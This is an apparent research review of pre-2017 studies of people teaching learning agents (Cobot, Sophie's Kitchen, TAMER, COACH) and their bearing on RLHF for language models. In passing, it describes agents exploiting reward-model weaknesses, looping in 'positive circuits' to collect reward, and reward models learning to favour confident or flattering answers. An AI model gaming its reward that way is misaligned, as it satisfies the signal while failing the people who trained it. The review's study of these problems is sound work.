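# Interactive machine learning findings on human teachers and their return in language-model feedback training

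## Training from human feedback and the test for a rediscovered finding

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model, today most often a language model, to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Developers pay people to judge the model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. Long before developers applied RLHF to chatbots, researchers in the neighbouring field of interactive machine learning built robots, game characters and image classifiers that ordinary people could teach live, and observed how they taught. Teachers gave less feedback or changed how they gave it over time, praised more than they punished, tried to express things the interface didn't allow, and taught differently once they could see what the learner had learned.

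It is reasonable to suspect that language-model developers repeated mistakes this research had already documented, but each finding needs checking separately, because developers may have known of a warning and decided against it. In *Power to the People* (2014), Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues warned that fields which use different names for the same work risk duplicating it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues complained in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that applications of human feedback often disregard human factors. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues, whose method language-model pipelines later adopted, cited several experiments with live human teachers and gave reasons for working differently.

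Here, "teacher" means a person who trains a learner live, as in the studies before 2017, and "rater" means a person, usually paid, who judges model outputs for a language-model pipeline.

### Reward, policy and reward model

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its policy, which is its way of choosing actions, to collect more reward. In a video game, the score can be the reward. With a language model, the model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the answer is the action, but nobody knows how to write a formula that scores good answers high and bad ones low. Christiano and colleagues described the same problem for a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer can write a simple formula that roughly captures the task, but the robot will often learn to satisfy the formula without doing what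 the designer wanted.

A person can give the reward directly instead, as in early teaching studies. Christiano and colleagues rejected this approach because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for anyone to score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the learner would have to wait for each score, and that people find it hard to give consistent numerical scores.

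The alternative is a reward model, which gives each output a number predicting how much raters would favour it. People judge a small sample of outputs, and the reward model scores the rest. In the 2017 experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. This took them between half an hour and five hours per task.

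Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the three-stage version of this method that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

1. Fine-tuning on examples. Contractors, from a team of about 40, wrote the answers they would want to see, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
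2. Fitting a reward model to comparisons. A comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of four answers amounts to six comparisons.
3. Optimising the policy against the reward model. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

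No person judges anything during the third stage. The reward model already reflects the raters' errors and omissions from the second stage, and training optimises for the reward model's score as if it were the goal. Even so, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes later variants that change these stages. Direct preference optimisation drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons, while constitutional AI uses human-written principles to guide the model in improving its own answers. Human judgements are still used, and in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls preference data the engine of the method and thinks it is hard to replace.

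### How a choice becomes a number

A rater says only "this one". The reward model has to produce a number, and the bridge between the two is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. If rA and rB are the rewards of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If raters prefer A 75% of the time, then 1 + exp(-(rA - rB)) must equal 4/3, so exp(-(rA - rB)) is 1/3, and the gap rA - rB is ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% preference implies a gap of ln 9, or about 2.20. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, since the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

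Training adjusts the reward model until its predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the model gave A a probability of 75%, the penalty is 0.29 when the rater chose A and 1.39 when the rater chose B.

Only the difference between two rewards affects how well they fit the data. Rewards of 1.10 and 0 fit exactly as well as 101.10 and 100, so Christiano and colleagues rescaled their rewards to an average of zero. The formula therefore has no term for a rater's general generosity.

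The formula also does not account for how a percentage arises. The 75% could mean that three raters in four firmly prefer A and the fourth firmly prefers B, or that every rater wavers and picks A three times in four. The reward gap is 1.10 in both cases, although the first is disagreement between people and the second is uncertainty within each of them. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook *The RLHF Book*, lists a related risk, that RLHF treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are not.

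Kaufmann and colleagues describe an extension that multiplies the gap by a reliability factor, β, which is higher for more reliable raters. A 75% preference again means a gap of 1.10 when β is 1, but it means a gap of 2.20 when β is 0.5, because a less reliable rater needs a larger difference in quality to choose correctly as often. So if a rater tires and the pipeline holds β fixed, the extra mistakes will make the reward model score the answers as closer in quality than they are. Kaufmann and colleagues say there is still no practical way to estimate β.

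### Live teaching and batch collection

In interactive machine learning, a person gives input, sees the updated system at once, and adjusts the next input. Amershi and colleagues define it by its updates, which are rapid (the model changes immediately after the input), focused (only one aspect of the model changes) and incremental (no single update changes the model drastically). They credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the term to human-computer interaction research in 2003. In Fails and Olsen's system, a user paints a few strokes on an image, sees how the program divides foreground from background, and paints again where it made mistakes.

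They contrast this with an ordinary machine-learning project in which specialists sorted proteins into groups for a team of biochemists. At each meeting, the biochemists reviewed the grouping and said, for example, that two proteins did not belong together or that a group was too small. The specialists then adjusted the parameters before the next meeting. The biochemists had plenty of influence on the result, but they could not try a change and see its effect immediately.

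Raters in a language-model pipeline are even further removed from the learner. Under batch collection, developers gather many judgements before training on them, so raters do not see the effect of their input. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the second and third stages, with new comparisons of the latest policy's answers each time, but most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had been through only the first stage. The 2017 experiments fell between the two arrangements. Contractors compared clips while the agent was still learning, and Christiano and colleagues found that collecting feedback during training kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. But the contractors still did not understand the algorithm or control how it used their answers.

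Kaufmann and colleagues regard the distance between person and learner as key to practicality, because the learner never has to wait for the person and the person need not be present all the time. But this distance changes which of the older findings could apply. Findings about teachers who alter their feedback after seeing what the last round achieved may not apply to raters working in batches, who never see those results. Findings about teachers getting tired of answering questions could still apply, because that fatigue doesn't depend on seeing the results.

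### The oracle assumption

The word "oracle" comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses questions for an oracle to answer. The oracle assumption is that a person answers every question correctly, consistently and without tiring. Amershi and colleagues titled part of their review "Users are people, not oracles", based on studies in which people grew annoyed with a robot's constant questions. Kaufmann and colleagues still use "oracle" for the human labeler in their formal definition of RLHF, although their survey also discusses fatigue, the order of questions, and preferences that people form only while answering.

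RLHF allows for rater error. The Bradley-Terry formula gives raters some chance of choosing the worse answer, and these errors are needed to estimate the gap in reward between two answers, because a rater who always picked the better one would reveal only their order. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under that assumption, no preference can exceed 95%, however large the gap, and a 75% preference implies a gap of about 1.25 instead of 1.10.

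The formula still assumes that mistakes are random, become rarer as the gap grows, and follow the same pattern for every rater at every hour. The reward model cannot distinguish a mistake that always leans the same way from a real preference. If raters reliably favour a confident tone, the model learns to reward confidence.

Developers could check how far real raters depart from this, for instance by measuring how often two of them agree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a review of major RLHF papers in which most methods sections gave no such figures. The reliability of those raters is therefore unknown, though not shown to be poor. *DxHF* (2025), which proposes a better rating interface, gives a reason for doubt, noting that comparing long texts is hard mental work and leads to omissions and biases. Tests that replace the rater with a program cannot show how reliable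 human raters are. Christiano and colleagues ran such a "synthetic oracle", which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, alongside their human contractors. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies evaluate new algorithms on simulated feedback.

What "correctly" means in this assumption depends on the role of the rater's judgement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' own judgement, supplying independent evidence about some fact, and carrying authority of its own. A rater who departs from the designers' view has made an error in the first role. In the second, she may have noticed something they missed, and in the third, her disagreement is part of what the developers want to collect. Developers who give raters different roles can therefore treat the same disagreement between raters as either noise or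 useful data.

### When a finding counts as rediscovered

An earlier finding has been neglected and then rediscovered only if it meets four conditions:

1. Researchers documented it before 2017, in people who were teaching a learning system.
2. The designers of language-model pipelines did not act on it.
3. Researchers measured a related problem in language-model feedback after 2020.
4. The same mechanism lies behind the earlier finding and the later problem; a similarity between them is not enough.

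The test includes a date because researchers can't neglect a result that doesn't yet exist, and the date is 2017 because the language-model pipelines built on a paper from that year. The test is also restricted to findings about people teaching a learning system. Without that restriction, almost any problem with raters could be called a rediscovery, since most have some precedent in psychology. Psychologists have long known, for example, that the wording and order of questions affect the answers, but this doesn't show that anyone had seen the problem in people training a machine.

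Whether designers acted on a finding has to be judged from the pipeline they built, because citations are not enough evidence. A team may choose an interface that removes the problem without having read the study, or it may cite the study and change nothing. The 10% allowance for random answers was a crude way of acting on a finding. Designers rejected direct human reward because of its cost, and although one can dispute that reason, the choice was deliberate.

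Without a later measurement, an earlier finding is only an unheeded warning, and some warnings turn out not to matter. A habit that caused problems for people training a simulated robot in 2008 may not cause problems for people choosing between two paragraphs. The measurement has to come from real raters, or from models that learned from their judgements, because a simulated rater makes only the mistakes its programmer gave it. The starting point is 2020 because the first applications to language models date from about 2019.

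The condition about mechanism is the easiest to skip, because resemblances are easy to find. For example, teachers tend to give more reward than punishment. If a teacher adds the same bonus, c, to every score, a learner that adds up reward over time can end up avoiding the goal it is supposed to reach. In a comparison the bonus cancels, since (rA + c) - (rB + c) = rA - rB. A later finding that raters prefer answers that flatter them would also be about people being too generous, but it would not be a return of the first finding. A preference for flattery changes the difference between two answers' scores, which a uniform bonus cannot do, so it needs its own explanation.

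A rough way to check whether an old finding has returned is to see if the remedy for the old problem would help with the new one. Switching from scores to comparisons removes a bonus added equally to every score, but it doesn't change people's preference for flattery. Fatigue is a better candidate for a finding that has returned, because answering many questions can tire a person whether or not the learner changes between them.

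## First studies of people rewarding a learning agent, 2000–2008

In 2000, Charles Isbell, then at AT&T Labs, and his colleagues let people teach a program called Cobot for long enough to see whether the teachers tired or lost interest. Cobot took part in LambdaMOO, an online chat community set in a text-only virtual mansion, where users talked in shared rooms and acted by typing verbs such as "hug" or "comfort". It spent most of its time in the Living Room, which usually held between five and twenty people. It was already popular there for answering questions about who socialised with whom, but it spoke only when somebody addressed it. *Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes what happened when the researchers let it speak unprompted and let users teach it what to do.

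### Teaching Cobot in public

Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, comment on the mood of the room, introduce two users to each other, start a conversation topic in one of four ways, or start a "roll call" in one of two ways. A roll call was a local word game in which one user announced, say, that they were tired of a news story, and everyone who agreed joined in. Any user could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment.

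Cobot credited feedback to its most recent action. But it also still answered questions, and when some users rewarded or punished it for an answer, the program credited that feedback to an unrelated joke or topic. Isbell and colleagues accepted these errors as noise.

The researchers also kept a separate set of learned values for each user and blended the values of the users in the room, because they expected a few people to do most of the teaching and did not want those people to control how Cobot treated everyone else. Cobot also had to learn quickly. In *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, a longer account of the project, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) reported fewer than 700 training examples a month and argued that users would quickly lose interest if their training had no clear effect.

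Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 3,171 of them, about one in twenty, received feedback. The feedback came from 254 users, of whom 218 gave it 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, whom the researchers called User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, nearly a fifth of those that received any.

Cobot learned almost nothing from most users, and its choices for them stayed close to random. It learned more from the few who taught it persistently. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for that user chose them 99% of the time. User S, who had 69 events, preferred comments on the mood of the room. Cobot's policy for User S chose those 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice among nine options. When either user entered the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards what that person liked.

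### Why the average reward fell

Researchers normally judge a reinforcement learner by its average reward, which should rise as it learns. Cobot's average reward fell, and Isbell and colleagues gave two reasons for the decline.

The tastes of LambdaMOO's users drifted. They valued novelty, and a feature that delighted them when new could irritate them later. Isbell and colleagues based this mainly on their own experience in the community and said it was difficult to quantify. Their logs contain a small example, in which User O seemed to dislike roll calls more when there had just been several.

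The other was that users stopped responding once Cobot behaved as they wished. They saw no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. A made-up example shows how this lowers the average reward. Suppose a user at first likes 30 of every 100 actions and rewards half of those, which gives 15 rewards, or 0.15 per action. Later the user likes 90 of every 100 but rewards only a tenth of those, which gives 0.09 per action. The average reward has dropped by 40%, even though Cobot now pleases the user three times as often.

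The evidence for this second reason comes from Users M and S. Both had clear preferences, Cobot learned them, and both gave feedback less often over the months. Isbell and colleagues also totalled the feedback, counting a punishment as much as a reward. This total fell too, so users had not simply switched from rewarding Cobot to punishing it.

However, two people are weak evidence for a claim about 254. Satisfaction cannot easily explain the silence of users for whom Cobot never learned a preference. They may have had only a passing interest, or seen no result from their few rewards. Some may have been annoyed enough to "gag" Cobot, a LambdaMOO feature that hid an object's text from the user. Without feedback, a learning agent cannot distinguish a contented user from one who has given up.

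### A simulated robot and a mouse

Cobot's users came and went, and they wanted different things. Andrea Thomaz, Guy Hoffman and Cynthia Breazeal of the MIT Media Lab ran a more controlled experiment with Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which every player taught the same task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), they objected that most earlier systems treated a person's reward like any other signal from the environment and assumed that people would use it as the algorithm expected. They wanted to see how people actually used it.

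Sophie, a simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven, and has to learn to bake a cake. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down, or use it on another object. The objects are flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray, and their possible arrangements give about 10,000 states. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt and reset the kitchen.

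The player teaches Sophie with a mouse. Dragging up makes a green bar, for a positive message, and dragging down makes a red one, for a negative message. Releasing the button sends the message as a number between -1 and 1. Sophie doesn't stop to wait for it. According to the instructions, clicking on an object first makes the message about that object, but the learning algorithm handles every message the same way. The researchers added the option only to see what people would do with it.

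The algorithm was Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q, of how good each action is in each state. After every action it updates the estimate:

new Q = old Q + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best Q in the next state - old Q)

If all the estimates start at zero and the player sends a reward of 1, the Q of the action Sophie has just taken rises to 0.3. Sophie becomes more likely to take that action the next time it is in the same state. The formula cannot represent a message about an action Sophie has not taken yet.

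Eighteen people played. Their experience with machine learning varied widely, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. They could train Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. The experimenter then tested whether Sophie could bake the cake alone and paid them $5 to $10, depending on how far it got. All but one of them taught it the task.

### More praise than punishment

On average, 69.8% of a player's messages were positive. Thomaz and colleagues found that most players sent more positive messages than negative ones even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. This counted against their first explanation, that players gave more praise because the robot was making fewer mistakes. Favouring praise even when the learner performs badly is known as positive bias.

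They offered two explanations. Players may have treated Sophie like a human pupil who needs encouragement, and may have felt bad about being negative. Several said in interviews that they thought Sophie would learn better from positive feedback. Alternatively, players may have stopped sending negative messages because the messages seemed to have no effect. A Q-learning agent responds to a negative message by lowering a number and then continues acting, so a player watching the screen could easily conclude that Sophie was ignoring the criticism.

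The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The bias appeared early, which fits the first explanation a little better, because players who abandon punishment must first try it and see it fail. But a quarter of a training session was probably long enough for that. In a later comparison, players who could give only feedback needed an average of about 816 actions to teach the task, so a quarter of their training would have been around 200 actions.

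The researchers planned a remedy for each possible cause. One was a separate way to send encouragement, so that players would not have to use the reward for it. The other was an "undo" response, in which Sophie reverses its last action after a negative message if it can, for instance by putting down an object it has just picked up. In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) argued that criticism means both that the last action was bad and that the next one should correct it. She reported that the undo response significantly improved several measures of learning. This result supports her interpretation of criticism, but it doesn't show why players in the first experiment criticized Sophie so little.

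Later researchers worked out the damage that positive bias can do to standard algorithms.

### Rewards for what Sophie should do next

Players also used the reward for guidance, which is feedback meant to direct the learner's next action instead of judging its last one. If they had been judging what Sophie had just done, their object messages would have been about the object it had last used, but for eight of the players, fewer than half were.

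Thomaz and colleagues then looked for messages that could only be guidance. At the start of the game, the bowl and tray sit empty on the shelf, which is not progress toward baking a cake. A positive message about either one therefore had to mean something like "pick this up". Fifteen of the 18 players sent at least one such message.

The algorithm wrongly treated these messages as rewards for Sophie's last action. If Sophie had just put down the spoon and the player, who wanted the bowl next, sent a green message about it, Q-learning credited the reward to putting down the spoon. Cobot made a similar error when its users rewarded an answer and the program credited a joke.

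The game may have encouraged this behaviour. It barred players from telling Sophie what to do but let them point at objects, so players who wanted to give instructions may have done so by pointing. Some players said they had not understood what the object messages meant, so a few clicks on the bowl may have been experiments. Still, most players tried to steer Sophie with the messages, even though the instructions described them as feedback.

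Guidance may also account for part of the positive bias. A green message on the bowl that means "use this next" counts towards the 69.8%, although it doesn't praise anything. People usually point at what they want, so feedback that mixes guidance with evaluation will tend to look more positive than their evaluations are.

### A separate button for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) derived three changes from their study of players: a channel for guidance as well as feedback, behaviour that makes the learner's state visible, and a response to errors. To make the learner's state visible, a later version used the robot's gaze to signal uncertainty. The guidance channel changed both the interface and the algorithm.

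In the new version, the left mouse button still sent feedback, but now always about the situation as a whole. The right button drew a yellow square around an object to direct Sophie's attention to it. The program paused for 1.5 seconds before each action. If the player marked an object during the pause, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved it; otherwise it used its Q-values as before. After Sophie acted, the player could send feedback, which updated the Q-values in the usual way. The guidance given by marking an object did not change them.

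Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) reported significant improvements from this redesign in a second user study. Their conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, has the same main title as the three-author study. Thomaz's thesis gives the figures for two tests. In the first, she followed a strict routine to train 20 robots herself on a simplified task, ten with guidance and ten without. In the second, ordinary players used a version with either guidance or feedback alone. The degrees of freedom in her statistics imply 28 players in all.

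| Average per training session | Thomaz, feedback only | Thomaz, with guidance | Players, feedback only | Players, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts at the task | 6.4 | 4.5 | 28.5 | 14.6 |
| Actions | 151.5 | 92.6 | 816.4 | 368.0 |
| Failed attempts | 4.4 | 2.3 | 18.9 | 11.8 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 4.2 | 2.3 | 18.7 | 11.0 |
| Different states visited | 43.5 | 25.9 | 124.4 | 62.7 |

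With guidance, ordinary players taught the task in 55% fewer actions and 38% fewer failed attempts. Sophie also spent 72.4% of its time in states on a reasonably short route to a finished cake, compared with 60.3% without it. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. But all these results for players had p-values of 0.01 or lower, which would stay below the usual threshold of 0.05 even if doubled.

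The gain could have come from letting players steer the search directly, from cleaner feedback, or from both. Players no longer had a reason to put steering messages into the reward, where the algorithm treated them as ordinary feedback. Thomaz's own sessions suggest that steering helps by itself. She knew how the algorithm worked and would not have misused the reward, yet she still needed 39% fewer actions when she could steer. The larger reduction among ordinary players might also reflect cleaner feedback, but they were teaching a harder task, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

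The number of actions also doesn't measure the teacher's work. With guidance, a player could send two messages for each action instead of one, and each action took longer because of the pause, so the player's effort will have fallen by less than 55%. The robot did need less experience, which matters if a failed attempt can break a real robot.

The MIT Media Lab's project summary, *Sophie's Kitchen*, concludes that a learner designed around these human habits learns more quickly and effectively. It also lists Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article, *Teachable robots*.

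### Rising feedback, falling feedback and fatigue

Thomaz and colleagues knew of the Cobot results and expected their own players to send less feedback as they got used to the activity. Instead, the rate of feedback rose through the first three quarters of training. By the third quarter, many players were sending about one message per action, and some were sending more. The average over a whole session was 0.77 messages per action.

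In interviews, players said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. This was hard to see at first because Sophie's early behaviour looks random, and the effect of training tends to show only when the kitchen resets after a failure and Sophie suddenly does better. The delay suited Q-learning poorly, since the algorithm benefits more from early rewards.

By contrast, many players tried sending messages about particular objects at first and then stopped. Several remarked that these messages did not seem to be working, which was true. People kept giving feedback that appeared to have an effect, which accounts for both the fall in these messages and the rise in the other kind of feedback within the same experiment.

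That rule fits the many Cobot users who gave a few rewards and left, but it doesn't fit Users M and S, who could see that their training worked and still stopped giving rewards. The difference may come from how long each experiment recorded rewards. Sophie's players ended the session when they thought it had gone on long enough, so a satisfied player took the test and left. Cobot stayed in the Living Room for months after it had learned what User M liked, so its logs included the period after the rewards stopped. Thomaz and colleagues also reported the rising rate only for the first three quarters of training, which leaves out the final quarter, when players were most likely to be satisfied. Sophie's players were also trying to earn a score, while Cobot's users could gain only a more agreeable chat room.

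Both studies can therefore be right about different stages of teaching. Feedback may rise while a teacher sees progress and has more to achieve, then fall once the learner does what the teacher wants.

Neither study measured fatigue, meaning a loss of effort or care caused by the work of judging. Detecting it would require checking whether later judgements were slower, less accurate or less consistent than earlier ones, and Isbell and colleagues had no such measure. They found that people responded less often over time, though their contrast between users and the "automated and indefatigable reward source" of ordinary reinforcement learning makes it easy to read this as evidence that people get tired. The workload was also light. User M's 594 events over five months come to about four a day, and User S gave feedback roughly every other day.

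Raters who must answer every question cannot stop giving feedback once they are satisfied, but they can answer less carefully when they are tired. Rest would help a tired rater, whereas User M would probably have given more feedback only if Cobot had stopped starting roll calls.

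## How human reward misled standard learning algorithms, 2009–2017

Cobot and Sophie both used standard reinforcement learning, which chooses actions by estimating the total future reward each is likely to bring. Knox and Stone (2009), at the University of Texas at Austin, argued in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that human reward calls for a simpler method. A person watching a learner can usually see where an action will lead and takes that into account before giving a reward. The reward already reflects the action's expected consequences, so the learner doesn't need to add later rewards to it. Knox and Stone built a system called TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this argument.

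### Acting on the predicted reward

TAMER learns to predict its teacher. For any situation and action, its model estimates the reward the teacher would give. At every time step the program goes through the same loop:

1. It collects any reward the teacher has sent since the last step.
2. If there was some, it compares the reward with its prediction for the last action and adjusts the model to reduce the error.
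3. It predicts the reward for each action now available and takes the one with the highest prediction.

This turns teaching into supervised learning, or predicting labels from examples, which is generally easier than reinforcement learning. In fast tasks, where several actions go by before a person can react, TAMER divides each reward among the recent actions. It also needs no special method for trying new actions, because if the teacher keeps punishing one action, its predicted reward drops below that of another, and TAMER tries the other.

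The second step skips periods when the teacher is silent, because the teacher may have looked away or may have stopped training, satisfied with the result. Cobot's designers had faced the same ambiguity. Knox and Stone also suspected that human reward is a "moving target", since teachers probably expect more as the learner improves, but they had not tested this.

People without technical training used TAMER to teach Tetris and mountain car, a standard task in which a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. TAMER reached a good policy in fewer attempts than programs that learned alone.

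### Why wandering can pay better than finishing

Learners that look ahead use a discount factor, such as the 0.75 in Sophie's learning rule. It is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value, and with 0.7 it keeps about 3%. TAMER in effect uses 0. With a discount factor of d, a reward of r at every step is worth r/(1 - d) if it continues forever and r × (1 - dⁿ)/(1 - d) if it stops after n steps.

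Suppose someone is teaching a robot to cross a maze. The teacher is encouraging and gives an average reward of +0.2 per step even for harmless wandering. The direct route takes ten steps and earns +1 for each, but the attempt and the reward both end at the goal, for a total of +10.

| Discount factor | Wandering for ever | Ten steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20 | 9.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 3.2 |

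At a discount factor of 0.99, the robot wanders even though the teacher gives five times as much reward for the right steps. To change this, the teacher would have to add about 11.4 to the reward for the last step. At a discount factor of 1, no finite reward would be enough, because the value of wandering is infinite.

The problem is the small surplus of reward on every step. If the teacher had ranked the steps the same way but given 0.3 less for each, wandering would average -0.1 a step and be worth -10, the direct route would be worth 6.7, and the robot would finish.

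In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem, where a circuit is any loop of behaviour that the learner can repeat. The positive bias found in Sophie's players makes such loops likely. Knox and Stone checked their own records for the same bias. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER, 45 gave more reward than punishment, and one gave equal amounts. Eight of them had trained Tetris programs that could not clear ten lines a game.

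### Testing the trap on a car and a maze

Earlier projects had mostly avoided the problem without discussing it. Knox and Stone noticed that all of them used steeper discounting than usual in reinforcement learning. Cobot's discount factor was 0.7. One project used 0.99, but its learner took 200 steps a second, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

To see what would happen without this protection, they set a reinforcement learner to maximise reward from models fitted to 19 people who had trained TAMER on mountain car, testing each model at 15 discount factors. At a discount factor of 1, the learner ended with the worst possible score under all 19 models, and at 0.99 it did so under 18. The researchers watched five of the failures, and in each one the car was going round in circuits. These learners collected more reward than the ones that reached the hilltop.

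But the 19 teachers had trained a program that used only the next reward, and they might have taught differently if it had also taken later rewards into account. In a second experiment, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a simulated robot live to find water in a 30-cell maze. The researchers randomly assigned each person a robot with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. They stopped the training after the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps, and kept data from 42 people.

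Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The drop from 0 to 0.7 was not statistically significant, but the drops from 0 to 0.9 and from 0 to 1 were. In 35 of the 42 reward models there was at least one positive circuit, so 83% of these robots would never have reached the goal at a discount factor of 1. (Knox and Stone's next paper gives this figure as 66.7%, probably by confusion with the share of teachers who gave mostly reward.)

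Positive bias depended on the learner. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) report that every teacher in the group with a discount factor of 0 gave mostly reward, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave mostly punishment. One teacher in the 0.9 group said that only the punishment key seemed to work. Because teachers were assigned to groups at random, the robot's behaviour must have pushed them towards punishment. Even so, half of the teachers who gave mostly punishment left a positive circuit somewhere in the maze.

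### Sending the robot back to the start

Heavy discounting avoids the trap, but a learner that considers only the next reward never learns the task's goal, so the teacher has to approve or correct each kind of move. Knox and Stone wanted a learner that could look ahead without falling into the trap. They considered making all reward negative but rejected the idea because it would work only if every way of ending the task counted as success.

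*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) addressed this problem by making the task continue after the robot reaches the goal. The program moves the robot straight back to the start, and the reward available from there counts towards the value of reaching the goal. In the invented maze above, repeating the direct route for ever is worth 1/(1 - 0.99), or 100, while wandering is worth 20. A bonus of c on every step now adds c/(1 - d) to the value of both options, so it no longer affects the choice.

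They repeated the live experiment with this change and kept data from 107 people. The robots now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1.

The researchers then tested whether the successful robots had learned more than the shortest route. They started each robot from ten cells off that route, and 18 of the 19 robots with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers blocked the route, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at 0.7 or 0. The robots that gave more weight to future reward had apparently learned where the goal was, although they may also have visited more of the maze during training.

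### When the same action earns different feedback

TAMER's model predicts one reward for each action in each situation. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that human feedback is instead policy-dependent, meaning that it changes with how well the learner currently performs, so teachers give the same action different feedback at different times.

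People on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green, an alright dog took a detour around it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. After every step, the person moved a slider between -50 and 50, labeled from a mild electric shock to treats.

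In fact, the dog learned nothing. It behaved as described for two attempts and always took the detour on the third. The researchers compared the feedback given for the first step of that third attempt.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | -18.3 | -23.5 |
| Good | -10.8 | -18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Tiredness may explain why feedback faded in earlier studies, but it cannot explain this result, because all three groups had already judged two attempts. However, MacGlashan and colleagues do not say how many people took part, and their instructions had drawn attention to the dog's record.

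They argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour:

advantage = value of taking this action and then carrying on as usual - value of carrying on as usual

Suppose the route across the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted path 10. The detour's advantage is then +4 for a bad dog, 0 for an alright dog and -4 for a good one. The feedback matched these signs for the bad and good dogs. Feedback for the alright dog should have been neutral, but its mean was the lowest of the three, though not significantly lower than the good dog's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the work to deep neural networks, describes feedback as a judgement of recent behaviour against the policy the teacher wants. That would explain the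 low feedback for the alright dog, but not the praise that bad dogs received for an imperfect route. People may well compare the dog's behaviour with both its usual behaviour and the behaviour they want.

### Feedback as an advantage

If feedback resembles an advantage, a learner can use it more directly. Many reinforcement learners have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and put the teacher in its place. They called the algorithm COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, and its basic rule is:

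change in policy = learning rate × feedback × the direction that makes the last action more likely

Praise makes the last action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A satisfied teacher can therefore stop giving feedback, as Cobot's User M did, without undoing the training.

TAMER can abandon a correct action when rewards fade. If rapid praise has raised its prediction for staying put to 5, and its prediction for moving forward is 3, a single later reward of 1 for staying put is lower than predicted and pulls that estimate down. If the estimate falls below 3, as it perhaps will, TAMER moves forward instead. MacGlashan and colleagues reproduced this on a small wheeled robot that they had trained with TAMER to stay put when it saw a ball and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded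 it once for this, it drove forward.

The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, including following a ball and shuttling between the ball and the cylinder. With TAMER it learned only three of the five, and needed repeated feedback for things it had already learned. But a co-author did all the teaching, and deliberately used techniques from animal training that suit COACH, such as fading rewards. The test therefore shows that COACH can work on a real robot, but not that an ordinary person would do better with it than with TAMER.

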